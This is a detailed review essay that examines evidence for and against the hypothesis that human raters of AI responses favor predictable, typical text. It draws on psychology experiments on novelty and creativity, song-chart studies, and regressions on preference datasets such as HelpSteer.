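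Whether people prefer the typical or the new probably depends on the situation. *The joint effect of typicality and novelty on aesthetic pleasure* links typicality to a need for safety and novelty to a need for exploration, and proposes that people prefer different products in safe and risky conditions. *Innovation is Appreciated When We Feel Safe*, by Carbon, Faerber and colleagues, reports that how much people appreciated innovative car interiors depended on the situation. Pressure on raters to agree with one another may therefore make them more likely to prefer the typical.

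In 2015, Graf and Landwehr proposed a pleasure-interest model with two stages of judgment. In the first, which is fast and automatic, things that are easy to process produce pleasure. People who are motivated to think further go on to a second stage, where difficulty produces interest if they can resolve it and confusion if they can't. Easy things can become boring at this stage because they leave nothing to work out. The model therefore predicts that raters with time and a reason to think will rely less on ease and give more credit to text that rewards the effort.

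### Products that don't quite fit

Zhang and colleagues cite a marketing paper, *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (Meyers-Levy and Tybout, 1989), among the psychological grounds for typicality bias. A schema is a person's set of expectations about a category, such as what a soft drink contains. The psychologist George Mandler had argued that a mild mismatch with a schema prompts people to think, and that they find working it out satisfying. He argued that they cannot work out a severe mismatch, which leaves them frustrated.

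In three experiments on new products, Meyers-Levy and Tybout found that people rated moderately incongruent products more favorably than both conventional and extremely incongruent ones, consistent with Mandler's theory. These results are better evidence for an inverted-U relationship between incongruity and preference than for a steady preference for the typical.

Peracchio and Tybout (1996), in *The Moderating Role of Prior Knowledge in Schema-Based Product Evaluation*, later found the advantage of mild mismatch only among people who knew little about the product category. The degree of mismatch made no difference to people with detailed knowledge, who judged products by what they associated with particular attributes. *The Interplay Between Advertising Claims and Product Categories in Food Advertising*, a series of studies with 594 participants, found the advantage again. Health claims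 for indulgent foods and taste claims for healthy ones led to better brand ratings than matching or extremely mismatched claims.

The most careful test found no curved relationship between incongruity and liking. Gao, de Hooge and Fischer, in *How Does Incongruity Perception Influence Product Evaluation?*, noted that most earlier studies sorted products into three levels of incongruity and showed each person only one level. They ran five online studies, each with between 101 and 165 participants, and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans. In the first two studies, each participant saw eight products that paired an ordinary item with a material, such as a backpack made of pineapple leaves, and rated from 1 to 100 how incongruous the material seemed and how much they liked the product.

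Gao and colleagues then fitted two straight lines, one on each side of a break point. If liking followed an inverted U, it would rise before the break point and fall after it. Both lines were flat in all five studies, for the group and for individuals. This result counts against a strong, general inverted U, but Gao and colleagues allow that they may have tested the wrong kind of product. A T-shirt made of bamboo is still obviously a T-shirt, whereas earlier experiments often used products that were hard to categorize.

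Text resembles the bamboo T-shirt in some ways. A coffee joke with an unusual pun is still clearly a coffee joke, and its mild strangeness may neither please nor annoy a rater. If so, most differences in typicality among ordinary AI responses would have little effect on ratings.

### Song lyrics and the charts

Berger and Packard (2018), in *Are Atypical Things More Popular?*, studied what people buy rather than what they say they like. They collected 1,879 songs from Billboard's download rankings in seven genres between 2014 and 2016, and used software to find the main themes in the lyrics. They then measured how far each song's mix of themes differed from the average of its genre. A rock song about "street cred", a theme more common in rap, would count as atypical.

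Songs with less typical lyrics ranked higher. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *To Climb the Charts, Write Lyrics That Stand Out*, the link remained after the researchers accounted for radio play, artist, topic, number of words and complexity of the language. The advantage was modest. The Marketing Science Institute's *Insights on Popularity* reports that a song whose lyrics were 16% more differentiated ranked about one position higher.

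The study's best evidence comes from 410 songs that appeared on two genre charts at the same time. These songs generally ranked higher on the chart where their lyrics stood out more. Each song was identical on both charts, so its quality and its singer could not explain the difference in rank. This comparison handles unmeasured quality far better than a regression on preference data can.

Some features of the result favor conventional text. The link was weaker in pop and dance, and Berger and Packard suggest that pop is inherently closer to the mainstream. The link held for what songs were about but not for their style, which the researchers measured by the use of small words such as prepositions and conjunctions. *Song popularity and processing fluency of lyrics*, a study of 271 songs that reached the top five in the United Kingdom between 1999 and 2014, linked readability and rhyme to a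 higher peak position, though not to more weeks on the chart. Together, the two studies suggest that listeners like unusual subjects in easy language. That fits Oppenheimer's finding that readers prefer plain words, but it doesn't support a preference for predictable content.

Askin and Mauskapf, in *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?*, measured features such as tempo, key and energy for nearly 27,000 songs from Billboard's Hot 100 between 1958 and 2016. Songs that differed somewhat from their competitors were more likely to reach the top of the chart than songs that sounded too similar to them.

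Chart data leave out songs so strange that nobody bought them, so these studies can show the disadvantage of being too typical much better than the disadvantage of being too odd. *How do song lyrics and music taste change over time*, a student project by Xiong, found the link between lyrics and rank in several periods, but its strength varied with the period and with the software's model of topics. Listeners also hear the same songs for weeks, so their choices reflect far more repetition than raters' choices do.

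### When the typicality weight changes sign

Because α is a constant in Zhang and colleagues' reward formula, a positive α favors the more predictable response however predictable the text already is. An inverted U needs a different formula. Let s be the average surprise per token, which is the per-token log-likelihood with its sign reversed, and let s* be the level of surprise that raters like best:

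```
r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) − c · (s − s*)²
```

The constant c sets how quickly liking drops on either side of s*. Suppose that s* is 2.0, c is 0.5, and a rater finds three sentences equally useful. "The coffee was hot" has a surprise of 1.7 per token, "The coffee was furious" has 3.5, and a cliché has 0.7. Their penalties are about 0.05, 1.13 and 0.85. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater prefers "hot" to "furious" about 75% of the time and to the cliché about 69% of the time.

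The first pair alone would give an α estimate of +0.6, and the second alone would give −0.8, even though the rater's taste is the same in both cases. A dataset mixes many such pairs, so its α depends on which responses the developers collected. If most of the losing responses were garbled or off-topic, α would be positive even if raters disliked clichés.

In the phrase experiment by Giora and colleagues, a straight line fitted to the four average ratings rises by about 0.16 points of pleasure for each point of familiarity, which would suggest a mild preference for the familiar. But the line predicts a pleasure rating of about 3.7 for the optimal innovations, whose actual average was 5.3. Researchers can guard against this error by estimating α separately for very predictable and very surprising responses, or by adding a squared term to the regression.

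The two formulas also predict different effects of training. With a constant positive α, training always pushes toward more predictable text. With an inverted U, it pushes toward s*, so a model whose text is already more predictable than raters like would get more reward by becoming less predictable. The inverted U is plausible for text because some researchers have found that human ratings fall when a model's text becomes extremely probable.

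Even so, raters who enjoy a twist could produce a repetitive assistant. The joke about the coffee that got mugged fits the definition of an optimal innovation, since the reader thinks of a robbery and then of a cup. A rater seeing it for the first time has good reason to prefer it to a flat or baffling joke. But that choice doesn't measure how a user would react to hearing the joke five times, so the assistant could end up repeating it even if raters had no preference for the typical.

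## Do human ratings of text rise with its probability under a language model?

In the preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, people preferred whichever of two responses was more probable under a language model between 52% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In older studies that included extremely probable text, ratings fell at the highest probabilities.

### The HelpSteer regression

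Zhang and colleagues turned HelpSteer's separate scores for correctness and helpfulness into comparisons in three steps:

1. They paired responses to the same prompt and kept the 6,874 pairs whose two responses had equal correctness scores.
2. They computed the per-token log-likelihood of each response under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base.
3. They fitted a Bradley–Terry regression that predicts which response has the higher helpfulness score from the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

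With ℓ standing for per-token log-likelihood, the fitted model is:

```
P(y1 beats y2) = 1 / [ 1 + exp( −α × (ℓ1 − ℓ2) ) ]
```

This version leaves out true usefulness because the method treats equally correct responses as equally useful, an assumption critics can dispute. The estimated typicality weight α was 0.57 under Llama and 0.65 under GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. If raters were indifferent to probability, estimates this far from zero would occur less than once in 100 trillion samples.

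Suppose two answers about how to brew coffee are equally correct, and the base model gives one a per-token log-likelihood of −1.2 and the other −2.0. The first is 0.8 nats per token more probable, a nat being the unit of a natural logarithm. Under the Llama estimate:

```
0.57 × 0.8 = 0.46
1 / (1 + exp(−0.46)) = 0.61
```

The Llama estimate of 0.46 is in logits (the logarithm of the odds of winning), so the more predictable answer wins about 61% of the time instead of 50%. Two standard errors either side of that estimate give a range of 58% to 64%. The GLM estimate gives 63%.

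A gap of 0.8 is larger than usual in these pairs. The published figures imply that the differences in log-likelihood had a standard deviation of about 0.62, and with a gap of that size the more probable response wins 59% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also report that the effect raises the chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points, but that increase covers two standard deviations. It compares a response one standard deviation less probable than its rival, which wins about 41% of the time, with one that is one standard deviation more probable, which wins about 59%. If the differences follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the more probable response would win about 57% of all the matched pairs.

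### A smaller weight and a larger odds ratio

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 28,283 pairs of responses to the same prompt, including those that differed in correctness. They added the difference in correctness to the regression, so that α measures the effect of probability after controlling for correctness. The weight α became smaller, but the odds ratio became larger. The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of winning rise when the log-likelihood difference increases by one standard deviation.

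| Base model | Pairs | α | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Implied standard deviation (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.57 | 1.42 | 0.62 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.65 | 1.47 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 1.80 | 1.29 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 1.83 | 1.24 |

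The two measures use different units. The weight α is the effect of one nat per token, while the odds ratio is the effect of one standard deviation, so it also depends on how far apart the responses are:

```
odds ratio = exp( α × standard deviation )

equal correctness:  exp(0.569 × 0.62) = 1.42
all pairs:          exp(0.456 × 1.29) = 1.80
```

The responses in a pair differ in log probability about twice as much in the full set as in the matched set. This is probably because pairs with unequal correctness more often include a response that is garbled, cut short or off-topic, and base models assign low probability to such text. Raters favored typical text slightly less per nat in the full set, but the gaps in log probability were wider.

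The weight is better than the odds ratio for comparing α with a figure from another dataset, because the odds ratio partly reflects which responses the developers collected. If liking follows an inverted U, the weight also depends on which responses they collected, as the invented coffee sentences in the previous section showed.

### Four datasets and five base models

Most preference datasets have no separate correctness scores, so Zhang and colleagues used a simpler measure for their second test. They took 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and counted how often a base model assigned a higher likelihood to the preferred response than to the rejected one. They tested five base models, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

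| Dataset | Who judged the responses | Preferred response more probable, range over five base models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% | 53.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% | 58.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% | 58.8% |
| Skywork Preference | Partly people | 58.8–61.7% | 59.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that human annotators prefer more typical text, but only two of the four datasets consist entirely of human judgments. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, and Skywork mixes human and AI labels. The effect is weakest in the human-labeled summaries, while the rate in HelpSteer2 is close to 59%. Strong evidence about people therefore comes mainly from HelpSteer2 and the original HelpSteer, which have the same developer.

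The written summary of the results gives rates 4 to 12 points above chance, but the plotted values range from 1.6 to 11.7 points. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error on each rate is about two points, so the lowest rate, 51.6% for summaries, is compatible with no preference. Zhang and colleagues also report that larger base models give higher rates. This is clearest for summaries, where the 70-billion-parameter model gives 56.4% and the two 4-billion-parameter models give about 52%. In HelpSteer2 and Skywork, though, a 4-billion-parameter model gives the highest rate.

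This test controls for less than the regression does. It does not account for correctness, so when raters reject a response that is both wrong and awkward, the pair counts in favor of typicality. Zhang and colleagues also do not specify here whether they divided each response's likelihood by its length. If they did not, long responses would score much lower, and a preference for longer responses would hide part of any preference for typical text.

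Still, the two tests roughly agree on the size of the effect. The regression implies that the more probable response should win about 57% of pairs matched on correctness, which is within the range for HelpSteer2. It is unclear why the effect is so small for the summaries. Raters can check a summary against the original post, so familiarity may influence them less, but nobody has tested that explanation on these data.

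Raters preferred the less probable response in about four pairs out of ten, a much weaker effect than press coverage suggested. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* reported that raters "almost always" picked the answers that the base models ranked as most likely, regardless of whether they were correct. The test on 6,874 pairs compared only equally correct responses, so it could not have shown that raters ignored correctness. With α at 0.57, the more probable response would need a lead of about 5.2 nats per token to win 95% of the time, which is more than eight standard deviations in the matched pairs. The very small p-value means that α is almost certainly above zero, but the p-value is small partly because there were thousands of pairs.

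### The likelihood trap

Five years before the typicality-bias hypothesis, researchers looked at probability and ratings for a practical reason. A developer must choose a rule for turning a model's word probabilities into text. If more probable text were always better, the developer could simply search for the most probable continuation. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, tested this assumption. (The first author is Hugh Zhang, who did not work on *Verbalized Sampling*.)

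"Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation" used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write continuations of short passages. On a five-point scale, 146 crowdworkers rated the quality of 100 continuations, selected to have widely different likelihoods. Average ratings rose with total log-likelihood up to −58.09 and then fell, which the paper calls the likelihood trap. At 30 tokens, the length of the continuations in the main experiments, the peak is at about −1.9 per token.

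Their examples show what kinds of text produced the curve. For a passage saying that the Atlanta Falcons had started the 2015 season with four wins, a reasonable continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, while one at −14 mostly repeated the passage. For a passage about a company's telephone menu, a continuation at −229 was a string of invented names and broken words.

These extremes limit what the curve can show about typicality bias. The curve falls largely because the most probable text repeats itself, so the fall doesn't show that raters dislike a well-made cliché. The curve rises partly because raters prefer sensible text to gibberish, as any reader would. The 100 continuations are too few to reveal much about the sensible texts between these extremes, which differ only in how conventional they are.

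Random sampling rarely produces text more probable than the point where human ratings peak. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's random samples were past this cutoff, so the drop in ratings mainly affects methods that look for highly probable text. The cutoff doesn't carry over to other models, since a stronger model gives a higher probability to the same ordinary sentence.

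They then tried to use the range where ratings rise with likelihood. Their method, selective sampling, drew random texts from GPT-2, discarded any with a likelihood above the cutoff, and favored the more probable texts among the rest. In a larger comparison, with over 38,000 ratings of almost 10,000 samples, it performed poorly against simpler methods that choose one word at a time, although it should have done well if likelihood were a good stand-in for quality below the cutoff. So likelihood can correlate with ratings across a mixed set of texts and still be a poor target.

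### Good text near the model's entropy

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes the expected information hypothesis to explain the likelihood trap. The information content of a text is its total surprise, and a model's entropy for a prompt is the average information content of the texts it would produce. According to the hypothesis, text that people perceive as human-like has an information content close to the entropy of natural language. Text with much more information is hard to process, and text with much less is dull.

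They tested this on stories, using GPT-2 trained further on writing prompts, and on news summaries, using BART, another language model, trained further on news articles. For each prompt, they estimated the entropy from 100 random samples. They then generated text with several methods, some that search for probable text and others that sample at random. Five people judged each of 200 examples per method and task, rating stories for fluency and naturalness and summaries for quality and accuracy.

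The best-rated texts and the human-written stories both had information content close to the entropy. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had higher average ratings than texts outside that range. Most of the worst-rated texts were too probable, and so carried too little information. The pattern remained when Meister and colleagues divided information content by length.

This slope is the opposite of the one in HelpSteer, most likely because the two datasets contain different kinds of texts. Several of the methods that Meister and colleagues used search for the most probable output, which tends to be repetitive and generic, so their data included many texts that were too predictable. If HelpSteer contains more texts that are too surprising, a rater with the same taste would reward higher probability there. Nobody has established whether modern preference data contains more texts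 that are too predictable or too surprising.

The hypothesis also changes the formula for an inverted U. The previous section treated the preferred level of surprise, s*, as a single number, but if Meister and colleagues are right, it should depend on the prompt. A question about the capital of France has one good short answer and low entropy, while a request for a story has high entropy. The same average surprise per token could then be too high for the question and too low for the story. A regression that ignores this would mix prompts where raters want more predictability with prompts where they want less.

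Meister and colleagues called their evidence preliminary, and the models they used are far weaker than current assistants. Their results are better evidence about which text-generation methods produce natural-sounding language than about how raters choose between two fluent answers.

### Human writing contains many improbable words

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) explains why the most probable text can be a poor imitation of good writing. It measures how often human writers choose words that a model ranks low. Many systems sample only from the most probable candidates at each step, for example the top ten. Across five open models and three kinds of text, about 18% of human-written tokens fell outside the top ten. Writers are usually less predictable in the words that carry their meaning than in grammar. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 models, 42%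 of the tokens in content words such as nouns and verbs fell outside the top ten, compared with 12% of those in function words such as "of" and "the".

Garcés Arias and colleagues also built detectors to tell machine text from human text using only the average log-likelihood under a reference model and the variety of word sequences. They compared the detectors' estimated probability that a machine wrote a text with 300 human quality ratings on a five-point scale, and found at most a weak correlation (0.097, p = 0.092).

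This estimate differs from the text's own probability because the detectors can give a high score both to repetitive text, which is very probable, and to incoherent text, which is often improbable. A weak correlation with ratings is therefore compatible with ratings that rise with probability, peak at intermediate probability or are unrelated to it. The average ratings by method are easier to interpret. Human text averaged 3.26, while text from beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, averaged 2.00. That agrees with the likelihood trap, though again for models much weaker than today's assistants.

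### The nearest independent check

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of the HelpSteer regression on human-labeled data. The closest evidence comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a short-fiction study designed for another purpose. Seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote each story. In each pair, one story came from a model trained for step-by-step reasoning and the other from a model by the same company without that training. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and the other 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

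The researchers also measured the perplexity of every story under Llama 3.1 70B. The reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs, yet its stories received 55.2% of the votes. If readers reliably favored predictable text, they should have preferred the other story in most pairs.

The average perplexities allow a rough comparison with the HelpSteer estimate. GPT-5's stories averaged 16.3 and GPT-4o's 9.5, a difference of about 0.54 nats per token. The two DeepSeek models averaged 8.9 and 5.1, a difference of about 0.56. With α at 0.57, the more predictable story should win about 58% of the votes in both cases. DeepSeek-V3's more predictable stories won 57.1%, but GPT-4o's won only 40.0% against one setting of GPT-5 and 37.1% against the other.

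These results are too uncertain to refute the HelpSteer finding. All three confidence intervals include an even split. The readers agreed with each other barely more than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paired models also differ in much more than predictability, so readers could have preferred GPT-5's stories for their plots or characters despite the less predictable wording. The perplexity measurements came from a post-trained version of Llama, while Zhang and colleagues used base models.

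Of the surface features measured, average sentence length correlated most strongly with readers' preferences (−0.59), and readers tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, even though its stories were less predictable. Readers may therefore have favored text that was both easier to read and more surprising, which would fit Oppenheimer's results on plain wording.

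### Length and other competing explanations

Many properties of a response besides its probability might predict its rating, and the best known is length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed 29,347 responses scored by 1,396 raters in PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries scored responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Because each rater scored several responses to the same prompt, the researchers could compare those responses directly and control for which model wrote each one.

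Length had the strongest link with ratings among the twelve features measured. A response one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.56 points higher. Scores were also 3.69 points higher for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 higher for lists and headings, but 2.14 lower for refusals and disclaimers. Raters also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. They may therefore have taken length partly as a sign of substance, and longer answers do sometimes contain more.

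Votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, give a somewhat different picture. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) jointly estimated the effects of length, formatting and language from 127,092 votes on 116 models. An increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 8.3% for length, 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for vocabulary variety. For evenly matched answers, this would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 52%, 53% and 54%, respectively. Length mattered most when both answers were short.

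The preference for varied vocabulary is not necessarily evidence against typicality bias, because a text can use many different words and still be predictable. In the story study, the reasoning models' stories had slightly less varied vocabulary than the stories they were compared with, but were more surprising.

Other data suggest that length sometimes matters less. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in the human preference data it examines as "consistent but modest". In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers deliberately generated outputs of different quality. Human judges preferred the better output 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so these comparisons cannot show whether the judges were rewarding quality or length. An experiment that reversed the lengths did not fully separate the two either.

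The same problem could affect the HelpSteer estimate. A language model usually predicts the later words of a text better than the earlier ones because it has more context. A long answer that stays on topic, repeats its key terms and follows a regular list format will therefore often have a higher per-token log-likelihood than a short one. If HelpSteer's raters also preferred longer answers, some of that preference would appear in α as a preference for typical text. Zhang and colleagues did not include length in the regression, so the size of this effect is unknown. In a dataset where long answers wander, the same preference for length could instead lower α.

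The French votes suggest that the estimated effect of a single feature often shrinks when researchers add others to the model. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text raised the odds of winning by 27% when it was the only feature, by 19% when they added other formatting features, and by 11% when they also added length and language. The HelpSteer odds ratio of 1.42 means a 42% increase in the odds per standard deviation, which is larger than any effect in the French joint model, but it comes from a regression with only one predictor. The two results also come from different people, languages and tasks, so comparing them can't show whether typicality or length matters more.

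A success rate of 59% is not unusually low for predicting human preferences. When PRISM participants later compared two responses from the same model, Chen and colleagues used the features they had measured, including length, to predict which one was preferred, and were right for only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs. Two responses from the same model are often very similar, which makes prediction harder, but the comparison suggests that a modest effect of probability could still be among the larger measurable influences on a rater's choice.

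Public data allow a better test. PRISM and Compar:IA both contain human judgments of several responses to the same prompt, but neither analysis includes probability under a base model, and the HelpSteer regression omits length. A researcher could compute the log-likelihood of every PRISM response and add it to the model that Chen and colleagues fitted, along with a squared term to detect an inverted U. Testing the expected information hypothesis would also require estimating the entropy for each prompt, as Meister and colleagues did by sampling from the model. If α stayed near 0.5 after these additions, the HelpSteer result would be much more convincing. If it fell close to zero, much of the apparent preference for typical text would be a preference for longer or better-organized answers.

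## Do people reject original work, and do experts judge it differently?

HelpSteer's raters never saw the probabilities that Zhang and colleagues later computed, so those probabilities are only indirect evidence of the raters' taste. Psychologists who study creativity have tested people's reactions to original ideas directly. Most define a creative idea as both new and useful, and some argue that people reject such ideas even while praising creativity. If raters also mark down answers for being original, that would support the typicality-bias hypothesis without relying on a language model's scores.

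### Creativity and uncertainty

The best-known evidence comes from *The Bias Against Creativity* (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2010; published in Psychological Science in 2012). They reasoned that it is harder to know whether a newer idea will work and that people dislike uncertainty, so feeling uncertain should bring the drawbacks of creativity to mind. Because most people feel they ought to favor creativity, Mueller and colleagues did not expect them to admit to a negative view of it, so they measured attitudes indirectly as well as by asking.

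Their indirect measure was the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words with two keys. In one round, creativity words such as "novel" share a key with unpleasant words such as "vomit", while practicality words such as "useful" share the other key with pleasant words such as "sunshine". Another round swaps the pairings. Someone who sorts faster when creativity shares a key with unpleasant words gets a positive score, which researchers read as a bias against creativity relative to practicality. A negative score means the opposite.

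In the first experiment, Mueller and colleagues told 28 people that they might receive extra money through a random lottery, and made no such offer to 45 others. A pilot study had confirmed that the lottery made people feel more uncertain. When asked directly, participants rated creativity (5.37 out of 7) and practicality (5.43) about equally positively, and the lottery made no reliable difference. On the implicit test, the lottery group averaged 0.15 and the other group −0.23.

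The second experiment manipulated tolerance for uncertainty. Half of 140 students wrote an essay arguing that every problem has more than one correct solution, and the other half argued that every problem has only one. They all then took the same tests and rated the creativity of a running shoe that adjusts its fabric thickness to cool the foot and reduce blisters. Other students had already judged the shoe highly creative and practical. The students who had argued for a single solution scored 0.07 on the implicit test, compared with −0.16 for the others. They also rated the shoe as less creative, at 5.06 out of 7 compared with 5.76, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations.

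This experiment shows less about rejection than the paper's subtitle, "Why People Desire But Reject Creative Ideas", suggests. The students rated how creative the shoe was, not how much they liked it, and they never chose between it and a more ordinary shoe. Even the lower rating was well above the middle of the scale. The implicit bias explains little of the gap. The estimated effect of the essay on the ratings was −0.64 points, and it shrank only to −0.56 when Mueller and colleagues held the implicit score constant, so about seven-eighths of the effect came about in some other way. Defending a single right answer may simply have made students more critical.

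As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication by an independent team. The closest study, Lee, Chang and Choi's *Why Reject Creative Ideas?* (2017), used a different source of uncertainty. It randomly assigned 192 students at a South Korean university to watch one of three short videos: a horror film scene meant to produce fear, a news report about abuse at a daycare center meant to produce anger, or a romantic comedy wedding scene meant to produce happiness. Fear involves uncertainty about what will happen, while angry and happy people usually feel sure of what is going on.

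| Experiment | Group meant to feel uncertain | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues, first | Lottery: 0.15 | No lottery: −0.23 |
| Mueller and colleagues, second | One-solution essay: 0.07 | Many-solutions essay: −0.16 |
| Lee and colleagues | Fear: 0.08 | Anger: −0.15; happiness: −0.20 |

The three experiments had very similar results on the implicit test. The frightened students also gave lower creativity ratings to two ideas, a network of self-driving cars that communicate and a road surface that generates electricity when people walk on it. As in the earlier study, the groups did not differ when asked directly about creativity. However, Lee and colleagues did not measure how uncertain their participants felt, and a horror film differs from a wedding scene in many ways besides uncertainty.

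Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the uncertain group's average score in each of the three experiments was within about one and a half standard errors of zero, so no group on its own showed a clear bias against creativity. All three averages were negative, which makes a mild bias plausible. The evidence is stronger that people normally associate creativity with good things more readily than they do practicality, and that uncertainty removes this advantage.

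Some features of rating work resemble the experimental conditions that made people less favorable to creative ideas. Mueller and colleagues warned that organizations may unknowingly create an aversion to creativity when they require gatekeepers to pick the single best idea. Raters face much the same requirement when an interface doesn't allow ties. However, nobody has shown that rating AI responses makes people feel uncertain, and the essay in the experiment was a much stronger prompt than the lack of a tie button.

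### Finished products and unproven ideas

If uncertainty causes the bias, the bias should weaken once people can see that a new thing works. In *The innovation bias*, Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied reactions to new products by tracking mouse movements rather than relying on ratings. In four preregistered online experiments with 272 adults, participants saw two products from the same category in the upper corners of the screen and moved the mouse from the bottom to one of them. When a path to one product bends toward the other, researchers infer that the participant was also drawn to the other product.

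When a current product was paired with a newer one, such as a car with a self-driving car, the paths bent toward the newer product in all four experiments. The paths also bent toward the older product when a current product was paired with an older one, such as a car with a carriage. Novelty can't explain this second result. Reis and colleagues suggest that people find any moderate departure from the current standard interesting, which fits the research on products that don't quite match expectations.

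Their earlier mouse-tracking studies had found the reverse for creative ideas. Participants' hands were drawn toward the traditional idea even when they ended up choosing the creative one, although this pull was much weaker when the creative idea was their own. Reis and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a product has already proven practical, at least to some extent, whereas a creative idea has not. This is a conjecture, since no experiment compared products and ideas directly, and the product results come from only ten categories.

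If uncertainty causes the bias, as conjectured, it should affect ratings of advice and plans more than ratings of jokes and stories, even though the typicality-bias hypothesis is usually illustrated with jokes. A rater knows whether a joke is funny as soon as they read it, but has to guess whether a business plan or an unusual approach to a tax problem would work.

How new an idea is also depends on the person judging it. Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch (2023) separate how novel an idea is in general from how novel it is to one evaluator in *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* They argue that people responsible for innovation look for new ideas but prefer ones they already know, based on research on mere exposure. Two field studies and a laboratory study supported the claim that familiarity improves an idea's evaluation. A stock coffee joke can therefore be familiar to one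 rater, who may score it higher for that, and new to another. A base model's single probability for the joke can't reflect this difference.

### Choosing between pairs of ideas

An older experiment is much closer to how developers collect preference data, because participants had to choose the better of two texts. Blair and Mumford (2007), in *Errors in Idea Evaluation*, asked 210 students at the University of Oklahoma to propose projects for a charitable foundation. Four doctoral students rated the proposals on twelve attributes, including originality, risk and ease of understanding. Another 165 students then played members of the foundation's program and chose between the proposals in 72 pairs. The instructions said that the foundation wanted to expand "along new and useful avenues".

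Blair and Mumford counted how often an idea with a given attribute won when it appeared. They found the following shares:

| Attribute of the idea | Share of choices won |
|---|---|
| Consistent with social norms | 57% |
| Likely to bring the desired results quickly | 55% |
| Complex to carry out | 54% |
| Easy to understand | 53% |
| Benefits many people | 52% |
| Average over all twelve attributes | 48% |
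| Risky | 41% |
| Original | 40% |
| Completely described | 33% |

Students who had just read that the foundation wanted new avenues still chose original ideas less often than most others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the drop from 48% to 40% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.33. That is close to the 0.35 that the Llama estimate from HelpSteer gives for a typical difference in log-likelihood. The first number concerns the originality of a proposal and the second the predictability of a response's wording, but they suggest that a modest penalty for unusual material is not limited to AI responses.

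The penalty is hard to interpret because of how Blair and Mumford built the pairs. All ideas had above-average ratings for usefulness. But when they tested originality, they paired the original idea with a less original one that had to score highly on at least six other attributes. Students may have picked the less original idea for those strengths, even if they didn't mind originality. The doctoral students also agreed only moderately on the attributes, with coefficients from 0.45 to 0.73.

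Some results don't fit well with the view that people just choose whatever is easiest to process. Ideas that were complex to carry out did well, and fully described ideas did worst. Blair and Mumford suggest that complexity gave students a reason to spend the money, while an idea that could be described completely in a few words seemed too simple to need funding. When students later recommended ideas for funding from the whole set of 144, they chose easily understood ideas slightly less often than average, although these ideas had done well when students compared ideas in pairs.

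The same experiment varied three features of the task that also vary in rating work:

- **Time.** Half of the students had 20 minutes, and the rest had as long as they wanted.
- **Strictness.** When recommending ideas for funding, half could name only five, and the rest could name as many as they thought deserved it.
- **Comparison with others.** Half heard that their final recommendations would be compared with other people's.

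Time pressure did not increase the penalty for originality, although a reliance on first impressions would predict that it should. In the paired choices, original ideas won 39.5% of the time under a time limit and 41.2% without one, and the effect of time was not statistically reliable. In the funding task, the penalty disappeared under a time limit. Students without a time limit recommended 5.4% of the original ideas, compared with 7.8% of ideas on average. The published averages imply that students with a time limit recommended about 4.8% of the original ideas, the same as their average for all ideas. Blair and Mumford think that hurried students stopped applying their usual criteria.

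Students recommended original ideas about a fifth less often than average, whether the criteria were strict (students could name five ideas) or lenient (they could name any number). According to the paper's abstract, original and risky ideas did better when criteria were lenient and time was short, but the detailed results don't support this for risky ideas. Among students with a time limit, risky ideas did slightly better than average under strict criteria and worse than average under lenient ones.

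The warning about comparison with others did not change which attributes students preferred, either in the pairs or in the funding task. This counts somewhat against the idea that raters choose the conventional response because somebody will check their choices. The test is weak, though, because the students had nothing to lose by standing out, while a paid rater may lose work.

Disagreement may also work against original responses. *We already knew there's a bias against creativity*, a trade-press article by Swift, describes a study in which people disagreed more about the value of truly novel ideas than about incremental ones. People also took disagreement over an idea's usefulness as a bad sign and became less willing to invest in it. If a developer discards comparisons on which raters split, the remaining data would contain fewer novel responses that some raters liked very much.

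### Judging creativity without a rubric

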